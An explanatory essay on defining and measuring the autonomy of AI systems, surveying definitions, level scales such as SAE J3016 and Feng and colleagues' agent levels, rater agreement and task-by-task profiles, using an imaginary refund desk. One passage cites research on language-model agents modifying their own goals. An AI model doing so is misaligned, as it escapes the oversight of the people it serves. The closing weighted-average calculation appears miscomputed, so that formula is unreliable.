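# How to define and measure the autonomy of AI systems

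## What autonomy means when it is said of a machine

The autonomy of an AI system is roughly the extent to which it chooses and carries out actions on a task without a person deciding or approving each one. People describe cars, drones and weapons as autonomous, and now also software that answers letters or writes code. There is no agreed definition of autonomy or unit for measuring it.

The word "autonomy" comes from Greek roots meaning "self" and "govern", and it first described a city-state that ran its own affairs, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026). Engineers first used it for machines unlike the conveyor belt and the assembly-line robot, for which people fix both the goal and every movement in advance. Definitions then loosened. One from 2016, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) compares with later ones, required a machine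 to work "without human supervision". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote in 2019 of systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and the EU's AI Act used the same phrase in 2024. Autonomy had become a matter of degree, but definitions differ on what the degree measures.

### Basic terms and a refund desk

A system is everything that people put to use: the rules or model, the surrounding software, any machinery, and the permissions they are given. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". A task is a piece of work with a goal, such as settling one customer's complaint. Automation means that a machine carries out the task, whether or not it has any choices to make. An intervention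 is any act by which a person stops, corrects, approves or redirects the system during the task.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for self-driving technology, leaves "operator" undefined and warns that such terms may have different meanings in law and engineering. It instead defines five narrower roles, including the driver, the dispatcher who sends a driverless vehicle on its way, and the person who must be ready to take over. An operating domain is the set of conditions for which the makers intend a system, such as places, users, inputs and times. The idea comes from the same standard, which calls it the "operational design domain". One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more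 than 25 miles per hour.

A language model is a program trained on text to produce text. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal. A tool is a function in other software that the model can call, for example to search a database or send an email. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent", even among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents by their independence from the user, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by what chooses the steps, as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

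An imaginary online shop could handle refund requests in three ways. Version A is a rule-based system, which follows rules written by people, such as approving any request that arrives within thirty days for an item under €100. It can approve a request, refuse it, or pass it to a person. Version B is a statistical system that gives the same three answers. Its behaviour comes from parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which a training program fitted to several years of past cases. It may behave much as if it had a thirty-day rule, though nobody wrote one for it. Version C is a language-model agent that can look up orders, write to customers and pay out refunds. Nobody has specified which of these it does first, or how often.

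A system's decision space is the set of actions and sequences of actions open to it across the situations it can meet, given its tools and permissions. Versions A and B have the same decision space, with three options for any one request. Version C's contains every sequence of look-ups, letters and payments that the agent could put together, including some the shop did not anticipate.

### Five properties under one word

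Someone who calls a machine autonomous may mean any of five things: that it operates independently of people, has many choices open to it, is capable, learns in use, or sets its own goals. These properties often occur together, which is probably why one word covers them all, but a machine can have some without the others.

A machine's independence from people is the share of its work that it does without human intervention. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, points out that airbags and fire alarms have long acted without human control. An airbag is completely independent in this sense, but it has almost no choice because it has only one thing to do.

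An agent can also have choice without independence. Suppose the shop makes version C submit every look-up, letter and payment to a clerk, who must click to allow it. The agent can still propose any of these actions, but the clerk decides whether each one goes ahead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws the same distinction using two agents. One can call only a calculator but runs in the background, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised. The other has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. Feng and colleagues say the calculator agent has more autonomy and the other has more "agency", by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out.

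Ability is how well a system does a task, which is separate from how much people let it do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes both a system that has broad permissions but performs long tasks badly and a highly capable system that works under close supervision. A version C with full power to pay but a poor grasp of the returns policy would be independent and have many choices, but it would do its job badly. Confusing ability with autonomy is probably the most harmful of the confusions, because people can easily mistake a good test score for a reason to stop checking.

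Learning in use, or adaptiveness, is a system's capacity to change its behaviour by learning while people are using it. Version B learned from past cases, but if the shop then freezes its parameters, it will treat the thousandth request exactly as it would have treated the first. It might still settle nine requests in ten alone. A different version B could update its parameters every night from the clerks' corrections but settle no requests by itself, because the clerks would still check each answer.

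Setting one's own goals is the most demanding and the rarest of the five properties. A driverless taxi selects its lane and speed, and in a large fleet software may also select the destination, but SAE International treats even this as automation "in accordance with purposes defined by the user", the user here being the dispatcher. Version C can likewise choose how to settle a complaint but not whether the shop gives refunds. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, which is choosing the means to a goal set from outside, from strong autonomy, which includes defining one's own goals and values. A system that sets its own goals may still lack independence. For example, a research program could propose its own projects but need a scientist's approval before starting any of them.

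Researchers who accept that "autonomy" covers several things still have to choose which ones to study in an experiment. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causes when AI is involved, describes autonomy as "multidimensional and continuous", but its experiments vary only "self-directedness", which includes freedom from outside control and the generation of both goals and means. Self-directedness therefore combines at least three of the properties above, and a finding about the combination need not hold for any one of them.

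### What official and scholarly definitions pick out

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) separates autonomy from AI. It treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of getting the task done. Its example is a driverless ground vehicle whose camera vision might rely on machine learning and whose route planner might rely on complex hand-written rules. The Department adds that a vehicle with no machine learning could still qualify as autonomous.

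Because of this separation, testers judge an AI component mainly by its performance, such as whether vision software recognises a pedestrian, and an autonomous system by its effectiveness on a mission, including the people and surroundings involved. Delegation can also change within one trip. The vehicle drives itself on clear roads, but when it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a control room, and a remote operator guides it past the works.

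On this view, versions A and B of the refund desk can have the same autonomy, because the shop can delegate the same task to each. The guidebook's scope excludes business systems that do not physically act, so it does not cover either version. The distinction still applies to them, because it does not depend on physical action.

The guidebook's glossary defines autonomy a second time, as a system's ability "to achieve goals while operating independently of external control", wording that the Department takes from a NASA presentation. This definition can conflict with the earlier one, which depends on what people delegate to the machine. If a commander delegates a task to a machine that cannot do it, the machine has autonomy under the first definition but not under the second.

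Other bodies' definitions differ more sharply. The table compares the Department's main definition with three others, including one from the framework for unmanned vehicles by NIST, the US standards institute.

| Source | What autonomy is | Property it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | A machine "being delegated to perform a task" | Independence from people |
| ISO/IEC | A system's capability of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control or oversight | Setting one's own goals |
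| NIST, as quoted by bidt | A system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act towards goals that an operator or another system assigned | Ability |
| Feng and colleagues | How far an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement" | Independence from people, as a design decision |

None of the four defines autonomy by the number of choices or by learning in use. Independence has the most support, and BSI (2024), the British standards body, adds to that support by defining autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. NIST and ISO/IEC disagree about goals, because NIST describes a machine that pursues goals somebody gave it and ISO/IEC describes one that can change its own. bidt objects to the ISO/IEC wording on this point and asks how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building the system.

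The ISO/IEC definition also fits poorly with the rest of its own standard. If an AI system serves human-defined objectives, then one that rewrote its objectives would begin to fall outside the category. The standard seems to accept this result. It uses a separate word, "heteronomous", for a system under outside control, and it refers to "varying levels of automation" where the OECD wrote of varying levels of autonomy. By that usage, all three refund desks are automated and none is autonomous. This is consistent, but it doesn't give a shopkeeper much help in choosing between them.

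Feng and colleagues' definition is the most usable of the four, but it needs one change. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which at a refund desk is the customer. The system's autonomy there depends on whether a clerk or a manager has to approve the payment, not on whether the customer stays involved. A working definition therefore needs to refer to any person who decides or approves, whoever made the request. This gives the definition at the head of this section, that autonomy is how far a system selects and carries out actions on a task without a person deciding or approving each one. The Defense Department's directive on weapons uses much the same criterion, whether a weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Ability, adaptiveness, decision space and goal-setting can then be named separately from autonomy.

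### Whether a machine can govern itself

Some critics object to calling any machine autonomous. For Kant, autonomy was self-legislation, in which a moral agent determines the principles of its own actions. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* argues that someone outside an "autonomous" system always has to determine its goals and rules, and the system then pursues the tasks it has been given. If that is right, "autonomous machine" is a misnomer.

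Some engineers also find "autonomous" misleading because it suggests something close to self-governance, according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), the magazine of SAE International. SAE lists the word among its deprecated terms and recommends against calling vehicles "automated," because it is the driving that is automated rather than the vehicle.

Those who keep the word reply that they mean it only in a practical sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls autonomy "an engineering and deployment property, not an assumption about consciousness". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) grants that in philosophy autonomy is the ability to decide one's own goal, but takes it in AI to involve the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. It adds that genes and surroundings condition people's goals too, so autonomy is relative even in humans.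 This somewhat weakens the objection, because a standard that excluded anything with goals shaped from outside would also exclude every human.

The practical reply is good enough for measurement, since one can count a clerk's approvals without settling what self-legislation is. But it does not fully settle the question of goals. The premise that goals always come from outside is open to dispute; Adewumi and colleagues cite work by Meinke and colleagues (2024) on leading models as evidence of agents modifying their goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) avoids this dispute with a rival definition, under which an agent is autonomous when nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever those goals came from. By this definition, a machine would be autonomous if its builder wrote its goals and then gave up the power to revoke them, but not if it generated its own goals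 and its owner could still override them.

The working definition leaves out retained authority, which is people's power to intervene even when they don't use it. Version C might run for a month without intervention, and so rate as highly autonomous by the count of approvals, while the shopkeeper could still cut off its access to the payment account at any moment. The shopkeeper needs to know both how often people step in and whether they still can.

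## Scales that rank systems by how much the human still does

People most often state a machine's autonomy as a number on a short scale. Each level describes a division of work between a person and a machine, ranging from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. To rate a system on a particular task, a rater asks who chooses the action, who carries it out, and when a person can or must step in. The rater then picks the level whose description fits best.

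The number is a rank. A system at level 4 leaves less to the person than one at level 3, but the scale doesn't show how much less, or whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces such scales to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) they described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision:

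1. The human makes the whole decision and hands it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one, which the human can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it.
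7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job, and its program determines whether to tell the human.
10. The program also determines whether to do the job at all.

The most important step is from level 5, where the system acts only if the human approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the human objects. Later scales have the same boundary under other names. The OECD's version, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, has a "human-in-the-loop" who must approve each action and a "human-on-the-loop" who can only stop one.

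The ten levels measure different things. The lower ones concern who selects the action, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 concern only what the human is told afterwards. By the working definition of autonomy, systems at levels 7, 8 and 9 are equally autonomous. A refund desk that emails the manager a list of its payments every evening would be at level 7, and one that keeps the same list until the manager asks for it would be at level 8.

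### Six levels for driving

The best-known scale today is SAE International's standard for driving automation, J3016. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) found no alternative as widely accepted. A rater can work up the scale by asking one question at each step and stopping at the first "no".

| Level | Name | Question that separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | (starting point) |
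| 1 | Driver assistance | Does the system steer or control speed for a sustained period? |
| 2 | Partial automation | Does it do both at once? |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does it also watch the road and respond to it, so that it does all the driving while engaged? |
| 4 | High automation | If something goes wrong, can it bring the vehicle to safety without a human taking over? |
| 5 | Full automation | Can it do all this wherever and whenever a competent human could drive? |

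Automatic emergency braking stays at level 0 because it acts only for a moment. At level 2 the human must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the human can look away but must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4 nobody in the vehicle needs to be ready to take over while the system is inside its operating domain.

The last question is about the operating domain, because by level 4 the human no longer does any of the driving. A shuttle that circles one campus at walking pace and a taxi that covers a whole city are therefore both level 4, although the taxi encounters far more kinds of situations.

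Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and nobody measures the level. A prototype taxi designed for level 4 is at level 4 even while a test driver takes over several times a day. Levels also apply to features rather than to whole cars, so one car can have a level 2 feature for motorways and a level 4 feature for parking. Its level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on.

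J3016 calls all of this "automation" and avoids "autonomous", partly because vehicles do not govern themselves. Robotics researchers first used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People later used it more loosely to mean "automated", which obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. SAE calls a car cooperative if it needs data from other vehicles or the roadside, however little its passengers do. People also disagree about which levels count as autonomous. Some use the word only for level 5, while others, including some US state legislators, apply it from about level 3 upwards.

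### Five roles for the user of an agent

Driving is a single task with familiar parts, but a language-model agent may write code and then book flights, so a scale for agents can't list the parts of the job. Feng and colleagues instead rank agents by the role left to the user. They describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, to show that the level is a design choice.

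At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. For example, the agent might suggest search terms when the user opens a browser. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time, and might, for example, keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent.

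At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks for the user's knowledge and preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read a log of what the agent has done and press an emergency off-switch.

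Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. In Feng and colleagues' example, a level 3 agent asks the user what format the finished report should have, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

Each level also requires the developer to provide controls, such as a way to hand work back and forth at level 2. These controls make the scale more useful than role names alone, because a rater can check whether a control exists. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's level, and a test of the least help an agent needs to succeed.

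### The same numbers on other scales

Two years earlier, *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) named its levels after the AI's role instead of the user's. As Lassiter and Bent summarise it, the AI is a tool at level 1, then a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. "Consultant" therefore refers to the AI at level 2 of this scale, but to the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels to become available as AI grows more capable, whereas Feng and colleagues hold that a developer can run a very capable model at any level.

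King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, applies this kind of scale to machines that do research. At level 0 the AI is an ordinary calculating tool, and at level 1 it does one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. At level 2 it links several tasks, but humans intervene repeatedly. At level 3 it chooses and runs experiments and learns from the results, to answer a question that humans have set. At level 4 it forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field, and at level 5 it identifies which scientific problems are important. From level 3 upwards the scale mainly tracks who sets the goals, which is different from whether the machine can work without approval. A machine that could identify important problems but had to submit each proposed experiment to a committee would be hard to place.

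Other scales for AI research cover the same range but number the levels differently. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by a team that built an AI model for mathematics and web search, defines level 2 as AI following procedures specified by humans. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) defines it as AI carrying out research over many steps, sometimes almost a whole project, while humans verify the results. A claim that a system "does level 2 research" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale is meant.

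The same degree of autonomy can have different numbers on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, required each agent to have at least "intermediate autonomy", a term from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Intermediate autonomy is level 3 on that scale, which the index equates with level 2 on Feng's.

### Rating the refund desks

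The three refund desks (A with written rules, B with fitted parameters and C with a language-model agent) are a simple example of how the Feng scale works. The "user" here is the shop's clerk, because the clerk could decide or approve refunds.

Versions A and B settle most requests alone and pass the rest to the clerk. That fits level 4, where the system involves a human only when it cannot go on. They get the same rating because the clerk's role is the same in both. Version C is at level 5 if the clerk's only means of stepping in is an off-switch.

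Two careful raters could still disagree about all three, as the table shows.

| Desk | One rater | Another rater | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, written rules | Level 4: the clerk sees only the cases it passes on | Level 1: people did all the planning when they wrote the rules | Whether planning done in advance counts as human involvement |
| B, fitted parameters | Level 4, for the same reason | Level 5: nobody can intervene in the nine requests out of ten that it settles | Whether to rate the whole desk or the typical request |
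| C, running alone | Level 5: the clerk has only the off-switch | Level 3: it asks the customer for details and preferences | Whether the user is the clerk or the customer |
| C, with a clerk approving every step | Level 4: the clerk is an approver | Level 1: nothing happens without prior approval | Whether the role name or the required control decides |

The last row matters most in practice, because agents are often introduced with a human approving every step. Feng and colleagues call the level 4 user an approver, but they list approval before actions among the controls for level 1. They also write that an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, which favours the second rater. But the level 1 user is also supposed to do the planning, and version C plans its own steps. Version C therefore fits neither description fully, and a rater who went by the role name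 would place one of the most closely supervised agents in the shop just below the top of the scale.

The disagreement over whether version C runs alone arises because, under Feng and colleagues' definition, the user here is the customer, so the clerk's involvement doesn't count toward the rating. A rater can avoid this by stating at the start whose involvement counts.

### Whether raters agree

There appears to be no published study of how far independent raters agree on Feng's levels, which is a serious gap because others already use the scale to sort agents by risk. The closest evidence comes from the agent index, which Feng co-authored. Seven co-authors used public documents to fill in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields.

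That is under 3 per cent, but it is weak evidence about autonomy levels. Only 30 of the 1,350 entries are autonomy levels, and a reviewer who sees an existing answer is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it alone. Most products also received a range of levels. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for instance, is rated "L1–L4", which is hard to dispute because it excludes only one level.

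Two studies of similar scales did measure agreement, with very different results. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted the answers into five levels. The levels are no AI, AI that makes suggestions, AI whose work needs sign-off, AI that the developer can veto, and AI that acts alone. Two researchers independently coded the answers of 67 participants. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

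In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 52 AI experts judged how much human involvement various occupational tasks would need, on a scale from H1 (none) to H5 (continuous). At least two experts rated each task. Their agreement was only 0.511 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers commonly treat about 0.67 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions.

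The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Choudhuri and colleagues gave their coders a fixed sequence of tests, such as whether the answer mentions approval, and told them to stop at the first match. They also allowed in-between labels, which about 8 per cent of the answers received, and their version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The raters' tasks also differed. The Microsoft coders classified short pieces of text, while Shao's experts judged what current AI could manage in other people's occupations. Neither group rated an actual product, so neither figure can be applied to the Feng scale.

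Written tests seem like the obvious remedy. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* includes a checklist with questions such as whether the system can carry out a clinical action by itself and whether a clinician must approve it first. When the answers point to different levels, the rater takes the highest level of execution the system is permitted. That rule would settle the argument over version B by placing it at level 5.

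### Averages, settings and the pull of the top level

Because levels are ranks, their averages can mislead. Suppose one shop runs two systems at level 3, and another runs one at level 1 and one at level 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first shop looks more automated. If level 4 were renumbered as level 10, the systems and the order of the levels would stay the same, but the averages would become 3 and 5.5, and the second shop would look more automated. Renumbering doesn't change the share of systems at or above a given level. For the level originally numbered 4, that share is zero in the first shop and half in the second.

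Researchers average these levels even though they may not be evenly spaced. Shao and colleagues took the mean of workers' ratings for each task. This makes tasks easier to compare, but it can make a split between H1 and H5 look like a preference for equal partnership (H3). Choudhuri and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes only an order, then repeated the analysis as if the levels were evenly spaced. The main findings had the same direction in both analyses. Averaging is therefore not always harmful, but researchers need to check whether it changes their results.

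A single level for a whole system hides more detail than averaging does. The *ZGCM-1* team rated its own use of AI task by task, giving level 4 to running experiments and deployment but level 2 to designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. The team concluded that autonomy is better described for each task than for the whole workflow. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes the same point about medical robots, for which one label can cover very different arrangements for moving an instrument, recommending a treatment and overriding the machine.

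The same product can also operate at different levels. Claude Code has a wide range because it resembles a simple chatbot in one mode but takes many steps without asking when automatic approval is on. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, sits at levels 1 to 3 while a user is designing an agent. The finished agent runs at level 5 when a database change triggers it automatically. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of a chat product may not anticipate when a request will lead to real actions, since they use the same text box for chatting and for requesting actions.

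Rating individual features, as J3016 does, would help here. "Claude Code with automatic approval is at level 4" is a better description than "Claude Code is at level 4" because a manager can see from it which setting to look at. This approach requires more ratings, and the list may become very long for agents whose permissions users can adjust one by one.

Most designers of these scales reject the idea that a higher level is better. J3016 states that its numbers imply no order of merit, and Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. King notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which offers a scale for large national research facilities, recommends levels 3 and 4 over level 5 because failed experiments at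 these facilities are expensive and users' experiments vary widely.

The disclaimers are harder to maintain when a scale's levels also depend on competence. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) defines a level 2 agent as one that handles well-defined sub-tasks alone, and a level 3 agent as one that can also decide when to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied this scale to language-model agents that sent emails, managed files and ran commands on a computer. It placed them at level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Agents that act this freely would probably rate higher on Feng's scale, which measures how little the user does. A low rating on Mirsky's scale can therefore describe an agent that badly needs supervision and isn't getting it, and a reader who took "level 2" to mean "closely supervised" would underestimate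 the risk.

### The case for abandoning levels, and for keeping them

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, went further than these complaints in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It advised the Department to stop debating levels and examine instead which functions to delegate, to whom and at what stage of a mission. The Board had reviewed the levels proposed in earlier defence studies and found them of little help to designers. It argued that levels direct attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together, and that they wrongly suggest engineers can build a vehicle to run at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a drone might hold its course by itself while a human chooses what to photograph, so it is at two levels at once, and the division may change when it reaches its target.

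This is convincing advice for designers. An engineer who has to decide what appears on the operator's screen learns almost nothing from "level 3". But part of the argument doesn't apply to the newer scales. Feng and colleagues built theirs around the user's role to describe the collaboration, and a rater can apply it to each function separately. The Board's point about simultaneous levels is then a reason to report several numbers, or a profile along several axes, but not necessarily to abolish the numbers.

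People who compare many systems, or write rules for them, need something shorter than a design document. Choudhuri and colleagues considered a scheme with separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, but chose a single scale so that they could compare tasks as different as fixing bugs and mentoring colleagues. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the driving levels as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice, and it uses Feng's levels for its own ratings. Driving is a favourable example, however, because it is one task and J3016 rates one feature at a time, which avoids most of the trouble with varying tasks and settings.

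*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that policymakers track how far AI has taken over AI companies' own research. It uses levels from AL0 to AL5 but aims to avoid reducing the result to a single number. Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, that AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90 per cent, and that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part the company measured. A California state agency has recommended making similar reports compulsory.

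Levels are ranks, so they should not be averaged, and shares of this kind avoid averaging by counting the work at or above a level. But a total of 26 per cent could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the work in every area, or all of the work in a few areas and none elsewhere. The second pattern would leave whole lines of research without human direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends reporting the level of each category of task, and including a warning wherever AI leads every task in a line of research.

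## Profiles of the decisions a system takes and the conditions it works in

A profile is a set of separate ratings for one system. It separates things that a single autonomy level combines, such as who interprets a situation and who acts on it. Some profiles cover only the decisions that a machine takes. Others also rate the difficulty of its task, its surroundings or its skill, but it is much less clear that these additional ratings measure autonomy.

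### Four functions instead of one level

Thomas Sheridan, who helped write the ten-level scale for undersea vehicles, later worked on an alternative. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far.

Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. For example, a shop's software might gather a customer's order history and work out that the parcel probably went missing, then pay a refund once a clerk decides to grant it. Three functions are automatic and one is manual. A single autonomy level would probably put this arrangement somewhere in the middle, next to systems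 in which the person and the machine share every function equally.

The model was also meant to guide design by predicting how automation affects the people who work with it, but the evidence for this use is weaker. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, accept that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions differ from real-life observations. This is a bigger problem for a designer who wants to know whether a clerk will stop paying attention than for someone who only wants to record which tasks the clerk does and which the system does.

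### Setting goals, reading the situation, choosing the next step

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) wrote *Trustworthy Autonomy* for people who test military systems. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They wanted a definition of autonomy that testers could use to identify which decisions a machine makes, and they based it on a theory of problem solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972.

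In that theory, a task is a "problem space" made up of states and procedures. A state is a description of the situation, and a procedure is anything that turns one state into another. Waiting counts as a procedure, because time passes and others may act in the meantime. The agent starts in one state and tries to reach a goal state. It may work through sub-goals on the way, and it may have to avoid certain states. Its picture of the situation is nearly always incomplete. For example, an airline pilot tracks airspeed and altitude but ignores the speed at which the earth rotates.

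To move through a problem space, an agent needs a goal, a view of its current state and a way to pick a procedure. Porter and colleagues define autonomy for a task as making the decisions involved:

- Executive autonomy is setting a goal, including any sub-goals and constraints. These are "should" decisions, such as "I should turn left at the next street" or "I should avoid hitting pedestrians".
- Perceptual autonomy is deciding what the current situation is. For example, a machine might receive the angle of a person's gaze and the width of the pupils, and decide from these whether the person is looking at it.
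- Procedural autonomy is selecting the next procedure, or a sequence of them, to get closer to the goal. An autopilot has this kind.

A system that makes all three kinds of decision for a task is fully autonomous for that task. If it makes only some of them, testers should name those kinds instead of calling the system "partially autonomous".

The three kinds of autonomy are not successive levels. A hard task doesn't necessarily require executive autonomy. For example, OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, could in principle win by choosing one move after another without ever setting itself a sub-goal. Executive autonomy isn't always the most dangerous kind either, since a weapon that misidentifies its target may do as much harm as one that chooses a bad goal. The definition is also broad enough to count a pressure-activated landmine as having perceptual autonomy.

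The main example is a machine that clears a minefield. The mission has three tasks: picking a path to clear, identifying which objects are mines, and disarming them. Once a person has ordered the mission, the machine may pick the path and identify the mines, but it may not decide whether to remove them. A person might keep that decision because the machine can't judge the risk of damage to whatever is nearby.

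Each task can be described using the three kinds of decision. Picking a path requires procedural autonomy, and also executive autonomy if the machine sets its own intermediate points or minimum distance from suspicious objects. Identifying mines is almost entirely perceptual. A person makes the executive decision to disarm a mine, but the machine may still have procedural autonomy over how its arm moves after the order. Calling this machine "semi-autonomous" would be accurate, but a tester would learn almost nothing from the label.

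Porter and colleagues insist that a tester's definition should rest on what a system can do, not on how its owners intend to use it, because nobody knows before testing how far to trust it. But the mine-clearer in the example lacks the freedom to decide on removal, which could mean that it is unable to decide or that someone has forbidden it to. A tester should record which of the two applies, because an owner can lift a prohibition overnight but can't fix an inability that quickly.

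### Refund desk C, task by task

Version C of the refund desk is the language-model agent that looks up orders, writes to customers and pays refunds. In this example, the shop lets it work alone, subject to a written returns policy and a limit of €200 per refund. The table shows who makes each kind of decision.

| Task | Setting goals and limits | Deciding what the situation is | Choosing the next step |
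|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a complaint | Agent: for example, "find out whether the parcel arrived" | Agent: whether the customer's story fits the records | Agent: which records to look up, and in what order |
| Writing to the customer | Agent: what the letter should achieve. Shop: what it may promise | Agent: whether the customer's reply answers the question | Agent: what to write, and when |
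| Paying a refund | Shop: the returns policy and the ceiling | Agent: whether the case falls under the policy | Agent: whether to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence |

Most of the shop's control is in one column. Even when the shopkeeper has written a careful policy, the agent still decides whether a cracked screen counts as "damaged on arrival", and generous decisions can cost the shop as much as a looser policy would.

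If a clerk had to approve every look-up, letter and payment, the agent would have hardly any autonomy by the working definition, but no entry in the table would change. Each entry therefore needs a note of whether a person approves the decision before it takes effect. With that note, the table correctly shows that the supervised agent plans nearly everything but needs approval to carry out any of it. Two careful raters could place this same agent at level 1 or level 4 of the scale by Feng and colleagues.

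The table also contains no quantities. An agent that picks one of three standard letters and an agent that can write any letter would both get the entry "agent" for choosing what to write. The three kinds of decision show where a machine has choices, but the size of its decision space has to be measured separately.

### Adding the task and its surroundings

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) rates a machine on three axes: human independence, the complexity of its mission, and the complexity of its environment. A working group of US government laboratories and contractors developed the framework under the standards institute NIST. Huang, Messina and Albus do not think a washing machine has a high level of autonomy just because it completes its cycle without human help.

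Each axis has its own metrics. Human independence includes the share of mission time during which operators interact with the machine, the share of the plan that people prepared in advance, and the operators' workload. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the amount of collaboration, and the number of decisions and how far they depend on one another. For environmental complexity, Huang and colleagues propose a "solution ratio":

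environmental complexity = number of possible choices ÷ number of correct choices

A robot in the middle of a flat, empty field can move in any direction without going wrong, so the complexity of its environment, measured as the ratio of possible choices to correct ones, is 1. If no choice is correct, the ratio is infinite. A refund agent with twelve possible next steps, three of them acceptable, has a ratio of 4. The ratio does not measure how hard a correct choice is to carry out. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, so the framework adds a separate rating of difficulty. It is also doubtful whether a language-model agent's choices can be counted, because there is no clear limit to the number of messages it could write.

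To score a mission, a rater breaks it into subtasks, scores each subtask on each metric, and takes weighted averages from the bottom up. In the worked example, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

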